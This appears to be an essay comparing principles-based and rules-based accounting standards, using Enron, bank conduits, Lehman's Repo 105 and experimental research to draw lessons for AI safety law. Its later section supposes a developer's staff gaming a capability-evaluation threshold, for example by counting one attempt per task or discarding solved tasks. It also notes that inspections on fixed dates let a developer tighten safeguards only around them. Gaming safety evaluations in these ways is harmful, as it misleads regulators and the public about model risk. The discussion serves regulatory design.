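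During the financial crisis, a speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing called the renewed build-up of off-balance-sheet exposures "eerily familiar" after Enron. Expected-loss notes were only part of that build-up. FIN 46 had from the start exempted some securitisation vehicles, known as "qualifying" entities. According to Deloitte's summary, the FASB's reform drafts proposed to end that exemption.

The FASB finished the reform in June 2009 with FAS 167, which requires a company to consolidate an entity if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's performance and stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant. Selling a note to a hedge fund no longer helps a bank avoid consolidating a conduit, because the bank still chooses the conduit's assets and manages its borrowing. To avoid consolidation, the bank would have to give up running the conduit,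 which is the business it wanted to keep. Banks can still argue about which activities matter most, and auditors have to be willing to disagree with them.

An AI law could create a similar loophole if it placed safety duties on whichever company paid most of the cost of a training run. A developer could find a partner to pay 51% and still make every decision about the model.

### Lehman's Repo 105

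Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, exploited a number that accounting rule-makers had offered only as guidance. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back at a set price, usually within days. In substance, it is a loan with the securities as collateral. If the securities were easy to sell, lenders typically wanted collateral worth about 2% more than the cash they lent. The bank normally kept the securities on its balance sheet and recorded the cash as borrowing.

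The standard for such transfers, SFAS 140, let a company record a sale only if it had given up control of the securities. The company had to put them beyond the reach of its creditors, even in bankruptcy, and leave the recipient free to pledge or exchange them. It also could not keep "effective control" through a repurchase agreement. A company kept effective control if it was bound to buy the securities back and had received enough cash to pay "substantially all" of the cost of replacing them if the other party defaulted. The standard said that applying this phrase took judgement, but that cash worth as much as 98% of the securities typically fell clearly within the guideline and other arrangements typically fell well outside it.

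Lehman treated this guidance as a bright line. For each $100 of cash, it handed over at least $105 of bonds or $108 of shares, so the cash covered no more than about 95% of the cost of replacing them. Lehman reasoned that because the cash couldn't pay for replacements, it had given up control of the securities, even though it had promised to take them back and still received the income from them. The lenders had generally not asked for the extra collateral.

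The sale replaced securities with cash, which left the size of Lehman's balance sheet unchanged. The balance sheet shrank when Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts. Suppose a bank has $450 billion of net assets and $27 billion of equity, a ratio of 16.7. If it raises $50 billion through ordinary repos and repays other debts, it has exchanged one debt for another and the ratio stays at 16.7. If it records the repos as sales, net assets fall to $400 billion and the ratio to 14.8. A few days into the new quarter, Lehman borrowed the money again and took the securities back.

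Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, established how much it moved at the end of each quarter:

| Quarter ending | Repo 105 and 108 | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6bn | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1bn | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4bn | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had described an item as material if it moved this ratio by 0.1. Repo 105 moved it by 17 to 19 times that amount.

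By then investors were pressing investment banks to cut their leverage, and Lehman estimated that a one-notch fall in its credit rating would require it to post another $1.7 billion of collateral. Lehman could have reduced its leverage by selling property loans, but only at prices that would have exposed large losses. Managers used Repo 105 even though it cost more than an ordinary repo. As one quarter-end approached, the head of a trading group told a colleague that "cost is irrelevant".

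Knowing the reporting dates in advance was as useful to Lehman as the 5%. Investors saw its balance sheet as of four dates a year, so the bank needed to look smaller for only about a week around each one. A safety inspection on a date fixed in advance would similarly let a developer tighten its safeguards only around that date.

Lehman also needed a lawyer to confirm that the transfers were true sales in law, and it could not find an American firm that would. Linklaters, a London firm, gave the opinion under English law to Lehman's London subsidiary. American parts of the group then passed securities to that subsidiary, which carried out the repos for them. This route accounted for $8.3 billion of the November total and $14.9 billion of the February total. There was no suggestion that Linklaters had broken British law, according to the ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify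 Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*.

The examiner did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with SFAS 140, because the answer made no difference to whether there was a plausible legal claim over Lehman's failure to disclose the practice. Lehman told investors in its published accounts that it treated repos as borrowing, and never mentioned the tens of billions of dollars of repos that it treated as sales. So even if the repos complied with the standard, Lehman's description of them was false. The examiner concluded that there was enough evidence to support claims against four senior executives and Ernst & Young.

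FASB's *Transfers and Servicing (Topic 860)* (2011) deleted both the replacement-cost condition and the 98% guidance, on the reasoning that control depends on a company's contractual rights and obligations, not on its practical ability to carry them out. If a company agrees, at the time of the transfer, to take back substantially the same securities at a fixed or determinable price before they mature, it now records a loan no matter how much collateral it gives. To record a sale, it would have to risk not getting the securities back on those terms.

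The words "before they mature" still allowed a company to record a sale if the repo ended on the day the security matured. The FASB removed that distinction in 2014 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2014).

### Drafting or enforcement

American accounting already had a broad principle at the time. Auditors certified that a company's accounts "present fairly" its financial position, and courts had held that accounts could mislead investors even when they followed particular rules. One could therefore reply to the SEC staff that new principles would achieve little if auditors and regulators did not use the one they had.

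Melone (2004), in *United States Accounting Standards*, comes close to this position. He thought the existing standards worked reasonably well, that rewriting them would do little to fix their alleged defects, and that a wholesale move to principles could not work given how companies hired and used auditors. Andersen's incentives at Enron support his point about auditors. The firm billed $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and Fastow partnership deals, on top of its audit fees, and then had to judge accounting it had helped design.

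The problem went beyond Enron. The SEC Historical Society's *Filling the Gaps in GAAP* describes managers who told their auditors, "Show me where it says I can't do it!" Investment banks would get one audit firm to approve a hypothetical transaction, then use that approval to sell the deal to companies, whose own auditors felt pressure to agree. In 2002 the SEC's chief accountant persuaded the profession's standards board to ban opinions on hypothetical transactions, but the ban did not change the accounting rules themselves.

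Benston and colleagues put more of the blame on the way the principle was written. Auditing standards presumed that accounts which followed the official rules would almost always be fair, so an auditor who had checked compliance with the rules had in effect done the job. They proposed a "true and fair override", under which accountants would depart from a rule when following it would mislead, and disclose the departure. They argued that adding rules makes an override more necessary. The SEC staff had rejected the idea. Because a company could also use an override to escape a rule it merely disliked, Benston and colleagues relied on disclosure to let readers challenge its use.

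The cases support different sides. An auditor could have caught Chewco by counting its outside equity, and rewriting the rule would not have helped if nobody counted. The conduits are much harder to blame on enforcement. Mellon's accountants challenged its estimate, and the bank then met the FASB's test. More inspectors would have found no violation, and the banks kept their advantage until the FASB changed the test.

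At Lehman both went wrong. The 98% guidance gave the bank an argument for keeping debt off its balance sheet, but its staff believed that by late 2007 no other large investment bank was using the technique. The examiner did not verify this. If the staff were right, the same guidance did not lead rivals to do the same, perhaps because their lawyers or auditors objected.

Ernst & Young, Lehman's auditor, also had a chance to object. In June 2008 a Lehman finance executive told the auditors that the bank had moved $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter. They spoke to the board's audit committee the next day but did not mention it. They also did not consider whether the repos had a business purpose, and the partner in charge described the effect on the balance sheet as a consequence of the accounting rules. The 2011 amendment removed the rule he was relying on but gave auditors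 no new reason to report what they had heard.

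## Experiments with finance managers and auditors

Enron and Lehman differed from more careful companies in many ways besides the wording of the standards they applied, so their cases don't show how much the wording mattered. Researchers can isolate its effect better in experiments, where they give two groups of accountants the same contract and the same reasons to hide debt, and change only the text of the standard. They then measure aggressive reporting, which means choosing the accounting treatment that makes the company look better when the facts support a different one.

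Practitioners' opinions are less helpful. For *Perceptions of CPAs and CFOs about Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2015), John McEnroe and Mark Sullivan wrote to 500 auditors and 500 finance chiefs of large American companies. Respondents strongly supported both kinds of standards and reached no consensus on which was better overall, although 91% thought principles left more room for professional judgement about whether accounts match economic reality.

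### What auditors let through

Much of the debate goes back to a 2002 survey by Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley. They asked 253 audit managers and partners to describe clients' attempts to manage earnings, which means steering reported profit towards a figure the client wants. The auditors described 515 attempts and said whether they had made the client correct the accounts.

Nelson (2002), in *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*, sorted the attempts by whether the standard was precise and whether the attempt was structured. A precise standard used a numerical threshold or specifically allowed or banned the treatment. In a structured attempt, the client had changed the timing or nature of a contract, transaction or activity, while an unstructured attempt rested on a judgement or an estimate. The table shows how many attempts auditors made clients correct.

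| | Unstructured | Structured | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise standard | 115 of 292 (39%) | 7 of 21 (33%) | 122 of 313 (39%) |
| Precise standard | 97 of 156 (62%) | 7 of 46 (15%) | 104 of 202 (51%) |

Clients structured 23% of their attempts under precise standards and 7% of those under imprecise ones. Auditors allowed 85% of the structured attempts under precise standards, because the client could show that it had complied. They were usually reluctant to argue that substance should override form, even when the standard included a warning that its criteria did not fit every circumstance.

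If the client had not structured the deal, a precise standard helped the auditor, who could point to the rule that excluded the treatment, a rule the client often seemed not to have known about. Nelson also reviews a survey of 93 audit partners by Gibbins, Salterio and Webb (2001), which similarly found that unambiguous standards strengthened auditors' position in negotiations.

Under imprecise standards, few clients restructured deals, probably because they could not be sure the auditor would accept the result. They relied instead on judgements in their own favour, and auditors let 61% of those pass. The auditors often said that the matter was subjective and they couldn't prove the client wrong. Sometimes the adjustment lowered the current year's profit, so it looked cautious and harmless.

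Overall, auditors corrected 51% of attempts under precise standards and 39% under imprecise ones. But that advantage depends on what share of attempts are structured. If auditors kept correcting 62% of unstructured attempts and 15% of structured ones, the overall rate under precise standards would also fall to 39% once about half of attempts were structured. The share could plausibly get that high in a market like leasing, where banks and lawyers sold ready-made structures.

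The survey covers only the attempts that auditors noticed and remembered. It also omits attempts that a standard deterred clients from making. The 33% figure for structured attempts under imprecise standards is rough because it is based on only 21 attempts.

### A fixed number and a flexible estimate

People can still interpret a precise threshold in their own favor, as they could with the estimates behind the lease tests. Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995) tested this in two experiments in which tax practitioners decided whether to take a doubtful position for a client. One group worked under a vague verbal threshold for how much support the position needed, and another under a stricter numerical one.

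Practitioners with the verbal threshold interpreted its wording generously. Those with the tighter numerical threshold could not do that, so they took a more favourable view of the evidence instead, and their decisions were as aggressive as the first group's.

Suppose a rule lets an adviser claim a deduction only if it has at least a 40% chance of being upheld in court. An adviser with no stake might put the chance at 30%. One who wants to please the client can reach 45% by treating two helpful court decisions as close to the client's case and an unhelpful one as distant. The adviser can document a reason for each step without lying about any fact.

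Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent this. In a study by Marchant and colleagues (1993), which Nelson reviews, more experienced tax preparers were more likely to choose a precedent that supported the client's position but fitted the client's situation poorly. Salterio and Koonce (1997) found that auditors followed past cases when these all supported the same accounting treatment, but tended to accept more aggressive accounting when the cases were mixed.

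Other experiments found more aggressive reporting under imprecise standards. Trompeter (1994) gave audit partners three cases, and they were more willing to accept a profit-raising treatment in the two governed by a less precise standard. But those two cases concerned uncertain losses and the third concerned the value of securities, so precision was not the only difference. Nelson cautioned that most such experiments gave people incentives to report aggressively. They therefore show that people use latitude when they have an incentive to, but not that vagueness always makes reporting worse.

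### Finance chiefs and the 75% lease

Vague standards did better than bright-line rules when researchers tested company managers instead of auditors. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers decided how to classify a lease. Some applied the American test of 75% of the asset's life, and others applied the international wording, "the major part" of the asset's life.

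The finance chiefs reported less aggressively under the vaguer standard. In one comparison, 85% of the 47 using "major part" recorded the lease as debt, compared with fewer than two-thirds of the 49 using the 75% test. The finance chiefs also agreed more with one another under the vaguer standard.

This result has less to do with structuring than it seems to, because participants received a finished contract and could not renegotiate it. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, by Hunter, Rose and colleagues, used a later version of the task, with a seven-year lease and an option to renew for an eighth year. The eighth year counted only if the renewal rent was low enough to make renewal reasonably certain, so even people with the 75% test had to make a judgement. They could interpret the option in the company's favour and then cite the 75% test. A real company could also have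 rewritten the option before signing, so the experiments probably understate how much a bright line lets a company do.

Hunter and colleagues also summarise two other experiments. Psaros and Trotman (2004) asked participants whether a company should consolidate another entity, and marginally more of them left the entity out under rules-based standards. Peytcheva (2018) showed participants a picture that can look like a duck or a rabbit and gave them a financial reason to call it a rabbit. Fewer people called it a rabbit under principles than under rules when the picture was ambiguous, but the type of instructions made no difference when it was fairly clear.

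*Judgments of auditors on 'principles' versus 'guidance' in lease accounting standard* (Tsunogaya, Sugahara and Chand, 2016) found that the phrase "substantially all" in a lease standard encouraged Japanese auditors to record leases as debt, while guidance of "approximately 90%" discouraged them. Stricter guidance of about 88% helped only when the client was in critical financial condition. The auditors' judgements also depended strongly on what they thought their colleagues would decide.

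### When managers think further ahead

Hunter and colleagues then found a condition under which the vague standard lost its advantage. Their 135 participants, from the United States and Bangladesh, averaged 18 years' experience. Each played the controller of a company that was slightly short of analysts' profit forecast and could meet it by keeping the lease off the balance sheet. Half read that the company's managers received much of their pay in shares they could sell at any time, while the others read that managers could not sell the shares for at least five years.

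Participants rated their decision from 1, definitely an operating lease, to 10, definitely a capital lease, so a lower number means more aggressive reporting. The average ratings were:

| | Shares managers can sell at any time | Shares locked for five years or more |
|---|---|---|
| "Major part" of the asset's life | 6.93 | 5.09 |
| 75% of the asset's life | 5.60 | 6.39 |

When managers could sell their shares immediately, the vague standard led to less aggressive reporting than the precise one, as Agoglia and colleagues had found. It led to more aggressive reporting when they had to wait to sell. Averaged over both pay schemes, the results for the two standards were almost equal, at 6.05 and 5.99.

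Hunter and colleagues suggest that preparers under pressure to raise this year's profit worry about auditors and regulators. When managers care about the longer term, preparers instead try to keep lasting debts off the balance sheet, and a vague standard gives them more freedom to do it.

The reversal is less certain than it looks in the table. The statistical test for an interaction between wording and pay gave a p-value of 0.026, meaning that chance alone would produce an interaction this large about 3% of the time. But individual answers varied widely, and the published averages and spreads imply a p-value for the gap between the two standards of about 0.09 with freely sellable shares and 0.15 with locked shares, both above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The firmest finding is that people using the vague standard became more aggressive when the shares were locked. The experiment gives weaker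 support for the claim that precise standards are better for companies with long-term pay, and it only weakly replicates the original result.

Some of the caution in these experiments may come from how participants understood "major part". Those who had worked with the phrase said the lowest percentage it could mean was 62.6% on average, well below 75%, so they had in effect given themselves a stricter threshold. Hunter and colleagues adjusted for this and their results held. When they kept only the people who put the phrase at between 70% and 80%, a much smaller sample, the interaction weakened and fell just short of even a loose standard of significance.

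### Who reviews the decision

Agoglia and colleagues also varied the strength of the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts. Finance chiefs using the precise standard reported less aggressively when the committee was strong. Under the less precise standard, the committee's strength made no difference, possibly because the vague wording had already made the finance chiefs cautious.

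In *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, Jamal and Tan (2010) gave experienced financial managers a reason to keep a lease off the balance sheet and asked how they would report it. The experiment varied whether the standard was principles-based or rules-based, and whether the auditor was oriented towards principles, rules or pleasing the client. The type of auditor did not affect managers' reporting under the rules-based standard, but under the principles-based standard, managers were least likely to keep the lease off the balance sheet when the auditor was principles-oriented.

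When a standard sets a numerical threshold, a manager who can cite it has little reason to care about the auditor's outlook. Without a threshold, the manager has to predict whether the auditor will look past the form of the contract. Jamal and Tan concluded that more principles-based standards would improve reporting only if auditors changed their outlook too.

Auditors also need support from directors, but two studies in Nelson's review suggest that they may lack it when a standard is vague. Knapp (1987) found that audit committee members were less likely to back the auditor in a dispute with management if the accounting issue called for judgement. Ng and Tan (2002) found that auditors were more likely to allow aggressive accounting when there was no authoritative guidance and the committee was weak. This seems to conflict with Agoglia and colleagues' finding that committee strength made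 no difference under a less precise standard, but they studied finance chiefs making the first decision, while Ng and Tan studied auditors giving in to clients. A committee could matter a great deal to an auditor who has to resist a finance chief, even if it has little influence on the finance chief's own decision.

Training may help auditors use a principle. *Do auditor judgment frameworks help in constraining aggressive reporting?* (Backof, Bamber and Carpenter, 2016) describes an experiment with managers and partners from the four largest audit firms. A procedure that made them weigh the advantages and drawbacks of alternative accounting methods helped them restrain clients' aggressive reporting. Such a procedure is cheap compared with hiring more inspectors, but auditors who reach a better judgement must still be willing to defend it against the client.

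### Fear of being second-guessed

As with companies under IAS 17, the usual explanation for the finance chiefs' caution is fear that someone will challenge their decision. Agoglia and colleagues found that concern about second-guessing by regulators and concern for reporting the economic substance of the lease both helped explain their result. If concern about regulators is the main reason, the benefit depends on the regulators and courts that enforce the standard, and American ones are unusually active. A country that copied the vague wording without similarly active enforcement might see no improvement.

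Nelson and Kinney (1997) found that auditors reported more conservatively when probabilities were ambiguous than when they were stated exactly. Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996) asked auditors to apply a standard that depended on whether a "reasonable estimate" of a loss was possible. The auditors interpreted the standard more conservatively for clients who exposed them to a higher risk of lawsuits and lost reputation. The wording was the same for both kinds of client, so the difference came from what the auditors stood to lose.

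*Accounting Guidance Flexibility, Auditors' Ethical Characteristics, and Blame* found that investors were also more likely to think badly of an auditor's ethics after a poor outcome if the guidance had been less precise. An auditor who expects this has a reason to be careful even without a regulator.

Hunter and colleagues, however, found no sign in any condition that fear of second-guessing explained participants' choices. Participants with freely sellable shares rated the influence of that fear at 5.4 out of 10 under the vague standard and 5.7 under the precise one. Concern for economic substance explained part of the pay scheme's effect under the vague standard. Participants' home country also made no difference to the lease decision, which is some evidence against a purely American explanation. But participants rated their own motives after deciding, and people may prefer to say they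 cared about substance rather than that they feared the SEC.

Raising penalties may not always increase deterrence, either. In *Rules versus principles, accountants' cognitive styles and professional penalties*, Stetson asked accountants how likely they were to approve an inappropriately aggressive transaction under pressure from a client. The potential penalty was either $250 or three times the fee for the opinion. Accountants were more willing to approve the transaction when the penalty was higher, whether the standard was rules-based or principles-based. Stetson called this surprising, and nobody in the experiment faced the penalty, so the result is weak grounds for abandoning fines. It does show that a larger hypothetical penalty doesn't reliably make people more careful.

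Fear can also lead people to copy one another instead of thinking harder about the facts. Jurors in an experiment by Kadous and Mercer (2012) returned fewer verdicts against auditors who had followed an industry norm when the accounting standard was imprecise. *How do auditors' use of industry norms differentially impact management evaluations* (Boyle, 2024) tested 191 managers. They judged audit quality by the transaction's features when the standard was precise, but when it was vague they thought better of an auditor who justified a correction by citing an industry norm.

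An auditor facing both groups therefore has good reason to follow the norm, which does no harm if the norm is right. Boyle recalls that around 2005 at least 274 American companies had to restate their accounts after a similar misapplication of lease standards. Hyatt and Reed (2007) attributed the errors to common industry practice, which companies and auditors had come to treat as the official standard. Firms bound by a principle can thus turn it into an unofficial rule of their own.

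### How far the experiments reach

Most of these experiments asked people what they would do in a hypothetical case, with no bonus, job or client at stake. Real pressure could make people more aggressive than they were in the experiments, or more careful, since a real mistake can end a career. Most of the evidence also concerns leases, which suit experiments because the two wordings are easy to swap. But leases are unusually clear transactions, with a fixed contract and known payments.

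A few experiments did pay participants for giving the self-serving answer. Brink, Gooden and Kohli Mishra (2014), in *The Impact of Rule Precision, Information Ambiguity, and Conflicting Incentives*, varied the precision of the rule and the ambiguity of the information. The two factors interacted when ambiguity was moderate. People reported less selfishly when ambiguity was high than when it was moderate. Moderate ambiguity may give people an excuse for selfish reporting that they are nervous about relying on when ambiguity is high.

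The experiments are also short. Each participant sees one case once, with no adviser selling a way around the rule and no chance to learn what other firms got away with. Nelson therefore recommends trusting experiments more for the direction of an effect than for its size. But the direction also varies across studies of vague standards. Auditors tend to give in to clients more under these standards, while finance chiefs often hold back. This may be because auditors are dealing with an insistent client, while finance chiefs expect to face an auditor and possibly a regulator.

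### A developer judging its own model

The tax experiments by Cuccia and colleagues are the closest to an AI developer testing its own model against a numerical threshold. Suppose a developer must add costly safeguards if its model completes at least 50% of a set of difficult cyberattack tasks. The model completes 46% with one attempt at each task and 54% with ten. Staff under pressure to release have a motive to decide that one attempt is the realistic measure, or that the tasks the model solved on later attempts were flawed. Either decision would lower the score without changing the threshold, just as the tax practitioners kept to the numerical threshold but revised their view of the evidence.

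Fixing the test procedure in advance, including the number of attempts and the tools the model may use, removes much of that latitude. But it also makes the requirement easier to structure around, because the developer knows exactly which result it must produce. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley's survey suggests that outside reviewers would seldom object to a model that its developer had adjusted to score 49% on the official test.

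The lease experiments give some reason to expect that a developer would decide more cautiously if the number were replaced with a duty to add safeguards if the model would "substantially help" an attacker. The duck-and-rabbit experiment suggests that this benefit is greatest when the evidence is ambiguous, as the results of capability tests often are. But the finance chiefs in those experiments belonged to a profession in which auditors, regulators and courts routinely examine such decisions, so the results may not apply to a developer that expects nobody outside the company to see its reasoning. Jamal and Tan's result implies that adding an outside evaluator would do little to make a vague duty more effective if the evaluator only checked that the developer had completed a list of tests.

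The evaluator's own incentives matter too. In an experiment by Beeler and Hunton (2002), which Nelson describes, audit partners judged whether a client was likely to stay in business. They read the evidence more favourably when they had set a low initial fee and needed to keep the client, or saw a chance to sell it other services. A testing company that hopes for a contract on a developer's next model has much the same incentive.

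Internal sign-off is a weak safeguard. Kennedy, Kleinmuntz and Peecher (1997) found that auditors considered a choice more justifiable after consulting another partner, even if the choice was aggressive or they had not followed the advice. Wilks (2002) found that audit managers were more likely to agree with a partner's preliminary view if they heard it before looking at the evidence. A developer could reduce that bias by having its evaluators record their conclusions before executives give an opinion on the release.

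Evaluators' judgments also depend on how they have to defend them. When auditors expected to justify a decision to someone whose preference they knew, they searched for and weighed evidence in ways that favored that preference. When they had to justify the decision's accuracy, they documented more of the relevant information and gave less undue weight to what they had seen last. Whether the threshold is vague or precise, an evaluation team has more reason to get the answer right if it reports to a reviewer with no stake in the launch date than if it reports to the executive in charge of the launch, whose preferred answer it knows.

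## What company accounts, lawsuits and economic models show

Unlike most of the experiments, published accounts and court records involve managers whose bonuses and jobs depended on the figures. The records' weakness is that nobody randomly assigned companies to one style of standard.

### Scoring how rule-heavy a standard is

Few standards are purely rules or purely principles, so researchers score how rules-based they are. *Explaining Rules-Based Characteristics in U.S. GAAP* (Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler, 2016) looks for four features in American accounting standards: bright lines, exceptions, large volumes of guidance and excessive detail. In an earlier study of lawsuits, the same researchers used such features to score standards from 0 to 4. According to CFO magazine, lease accounting scored 4, while the standard on contingent liabilities, such as damages a company may have to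 pay if it loses a court case, scored 0 because it calls for judgement.

The score measures both bright lines and complexity. A law consisting of a single training-compute threshold would have only one of the four features, and a standard with no numbers could have the other three. Findings in this literature about "rules-based" standards may therefore be due to the standards' length rather than their thresholds.

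Companies also use different accounting standards for reasons that independently affect their accounts. A bank that trades complicated derivatives uses rule-heavy standards every day, while a chain of hairdressers rarely does. If the bank's profit figures are less reliable, the cause may be the way the standards are written or the difficulty of valuing derivatives.

Rules also tend to accumulate where companies want them. Donelson and colleagues tested five explanations for why some American accounting standards acquired more rules than others. The risk of lawsuits and the complexity of the subject were most consistently linked to more rules. They found less evidence for the other three explanations, which were how common the transactions are, how old the standard is, and regulators' desire to stop opportunistic reporting. The weak result for common transactions fits poorly with Kaplow's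 economic argument that rules are more worthwhile when people apply a requirement often. The researchers call their findings descriptive because market and political forces shape standards, which makes causes hard to identify. They also had trouble separating the effect of having many rules from the complexity of the standard and of the transactions it covers.

Robert Herz, who chaired the FASB, told CFO magazine in 2006 that auditors and finance chiefs kept asking the board to confirm commonsense treatments in writing because they feared being second-guessed. His account fits the lawsuit explanation. The board had issued some 40 staff positions since 2003. McInnis doubted that a switch to principles would last under that pressure. "I'm not sure it would stay that way," he told the magazine. An AI regulator that starts with principles should expect similar requests from developers, and each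 answer it publishes can become a safe harbour.

### What investors and auditors make of the accounts

Folsom and colleagues (2017), in *Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes*, found that profit figures were, on average, more useful to investors at companies that rely more on principles. Managers generally used the extra discretion to convey the economic substance of their transactions better. If principles mostly helped managers mislead people, the figures should have been less useful at those companies.

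The exceptions came where managers had the most to gain. Companies used the discretion to manage earnings when they were near bankruptcy, issuing shares or growing fast, or when their profit was close to a prominent benchmark. So a principle can work well in most years but fail when a company badly needs money. A regulator with few inspectors could use this pattern to decide whom to inspect. For an AI developer, the risky moments might be a funding round or the weeks before a delayed release.

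Auditors charge more when they expect trouble, so their fees offer another way to compare principles with rules. Drum, Liu and Wan (2025), in *The Relationship between Principles-Based Accounting Rules and Audit Fees*, examined 8,046 company-years from 2000 to 2006 and found lower fees where companies' standards were more principles-based. Cho and Krishnan (2023), in *Principles-based accounting standards and audit outcomes*, also found lower fees and quicker audits, but fees were higher at principles-reliant companies with strong incentives to manage earnings. The generally lower fees are weak evidence for principles, since companies with simple businesses are cheap to audit however their standards are written. The higher fees are more informative because they appear in the same kind of company that Folsom and colleagues found using discretion strategically.

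Comparing countries avoids some of these problems but creates others. Daniel Thornton and Erin Webster compared the accruals of companies reporting under Canada's relatively principles-based standards with those of companies reporting under American standards. Accruals are the part of reported profit that depends more on estimates and timing than on cash received. CFO reports that they found some evidence of better results under the Canadian approach, but concluded that "stronger U.S. oversight and greater litigation risk" made up for any difference. If they are right, a country can get similar accounts from detailed rules with tough enforcement or from principles with milder enforcement. The comparison cannot show what Canadian principles would have achieved with American enforcement.

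### Who gets sued

Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler (2012), in *Rules-based accounting standards and litigation*, found that shareholders sued less often over rule-heavy standards, but found no link between the style of the standard and how the suits ended. Before anyone had data on lawsuits, some people thought detailed rules would shield companies, while others thought that breaking a detailed rule would give shareholders a clear case.

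The University of Iowa's *Study finds rules-based accounting standards shield firms from litigation* (2013) describes research on 353 shareholder class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. In 189 of them, the company had restated its accounts, admitting that earlier figures were wrong. The researchers compared these with 84 restatements that had not led to a lawsuit and found that companies that had broken rule-heavy standards were less likely to have been sued. In the other 164 suits, the company had not restated its accounts. The shareholders had only public information when they sued, and they tended to allege breaches of principles, which required less specific evidence.

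The researchers' explanation is that shareholders had to prove a company had broken the standard deliberately, and a company that breaks one of many layers of lease rules can plausibly call it an innocent mistake. The breach itself was easy to prove, as lawyers usually assume breaches of rules are, because the company had admitted it. But the complexity of the rule made the motive harder to prove. That lowers *p*, the chance of an adverse finding, for a company that broke the rule on purpose. A safety law could remove this defence by penalising a missed threshold whatever the developer intended.

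This protection from lawsuits may not be a bad thing. Companies probably do make more honest mistakes with complicated standards, and if so, shareholders' lawyers were right not to sue over many of them. The researchers also could not observe complaints that lawyers dropped before filing, or tell whether simpler standards would have led to fewer restatements.

Fear of lawsuits can also defeat the purpose of a principle. *The 'Principles' Paradox* (2008), an essay on financial regulation, argues that someone who faces unpredictable liability will follow the most conservative reading of a principle, in effect treating it as a rule. The essay proposes protecting judgements made in good faith. In 2006 Scott Taub, the SEC's deputy chief accountant, described a similar practice. He recalled six cases in two months in which the staff had preferred a different reading but accepted the company's because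 it had been reached through a reasonable process. But managers often sincerely believe a reading that suits them, so a good-faith defence also protects self-serving interpretation. A regulator would have to examine how the company reached its decision, which takes more work than asking whether the managers meant well.

### When Europe changed its standards and its enforcers

The largest natural experiment in this field began when the European Union required most listed companies to use international accounting standards (IFRS) for financial years ending on or after 31 December 2005. Many countries outside the EU adopted them around the same time. Early studies found that shares became easier and cheaper to trade afterwards, and many people credited the new standards, although the EU had also told its members to enforce them properly and left each to decide how.

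Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, tried to separate the effects of mandatory IFRS reporting from those of tougher enforcement. They surveyed securities regulators and technical partners at the audit firm PwC about whether and when each country had substantially toughened its enforcement. They followed share trading in 56 countries from 2001 to 2009, using 613,752 quarterly observations of companies. Their main measures were the gap between buying and selling prices, which narrows when traders feel better informed, and an index combining that gap with three other signs of how costly trading is.

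Five countries had toughened enforcement when they made the switch: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Finland had not enforced its accounting standards at all before 2005. Germany set up a private panel that examined about 130 companies a year, 15% of those listed, and found errors in roughly a third. The panel had no formal powers, but it could refer uncooperative companies to the financial regulator. Norway's new authority sent every listed company a list of possible sanctions. Britain's review panel, which had previously waited for complaints, began choosing accounts to review, partly at random and partly by risk.

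Christensen and colleagues used differences in companies' accounting calendars to rule out coincidences. A company whose year ended in December published its first compulsory IFRS accounts months before one whose year ended in June, so a general improvement in the market would not have followed the same staggered pattern. They also allowed for five other EU financial laws that took effect in those years. The results for the different groups were as follows:

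| What changed | Improvement in ease of trading |
|---|---|
| IFRS and tougher enforcement together (five European countries) | 18% to 23% |
| IFRS without tougher enforcement, elsewhere in the EU | no clear improvement |
| IFRS outside the EU | none |
| Tougher enforcement in IFRS countries, at a different time from the switch | 16% |
| Tougher enforcement without IFRS (Japan) | 15% |

In the five countries, investors' trading costs fell by $0.35 million to $1.5 million a year for the average company, depending on the measure, and by $0.11 million to $0.29 million for the median company.

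Sound courts and regulators alone don't seem to explain the gains in the five countries. The researchers checked this by looking at other countries with high-quality regulation. Australia, for example, had an enforcement system much like Britain's and adopted the same standards without toughening enforcement. Its companies saw no significant gain, though Australia may have had less room to improve.

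Companies that had adopted IFRS voluntarily before 2005 provide the cleanest test. Their standards hardly changed when IFRS became compulsory, but those in the five countries now faced a tougher enforcer, and their shares became easier to trade by about as much as those of companies switching for the first time. Voluntary adopters in EU countries where enforcement did not change saw no such gain. Within the five countries, gains were generally larger where the old national standards had already resembled IFRS. One would expect the opposite if the new standards' text were responsible, although five countries are too few to prove much.

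Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, read the same evidence as suggesting instead that both the standards and the enforcement helped, with the largest benefits where countries combined them. One of the original researchers' own calculations gives this some support. IFRS alone had no significant effect and enforcement alone had a strong one. Combining them brought an extra gain on the price-gap measure, but not on the broader index. The standards may therefore have made enforcement more effective, but it is much harder to argue from these data that they achieved much without it.

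Christensen and colleagues also qualify their positive claim. Germany tightened its regulation of auditors in the same year, and similar changes may have contributed to the results in other countries. The countries chose to reform, so the same reforms might do less in countries that have not. The study leaves out the costs of enforcement and measures only how easily shares traded, which does not directly show how honest the accounts were.

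The study also does not compare principles with bright-line rules directly, because IFRS leaves managers a lot of discretion, but so did several of the national standards it replaced. It does suggest that a new requirement that relies heavily on judgement is unlikely to change much if the government leaves enforcement as it was. The enforcement that seems to have worked was fairly modest. If the German panel had picked its 15% entirely at random each year, a company would have had a 56% chance of at least one examination in five years. An error usually led to publicity and a correction, which mattered because share prices reacted. An AI regulator could easily copy the random selection, but publicity would deter a developer less if its customers and investors did not care about the breach.

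### Weak evidence, strong evidence and the auditor's price

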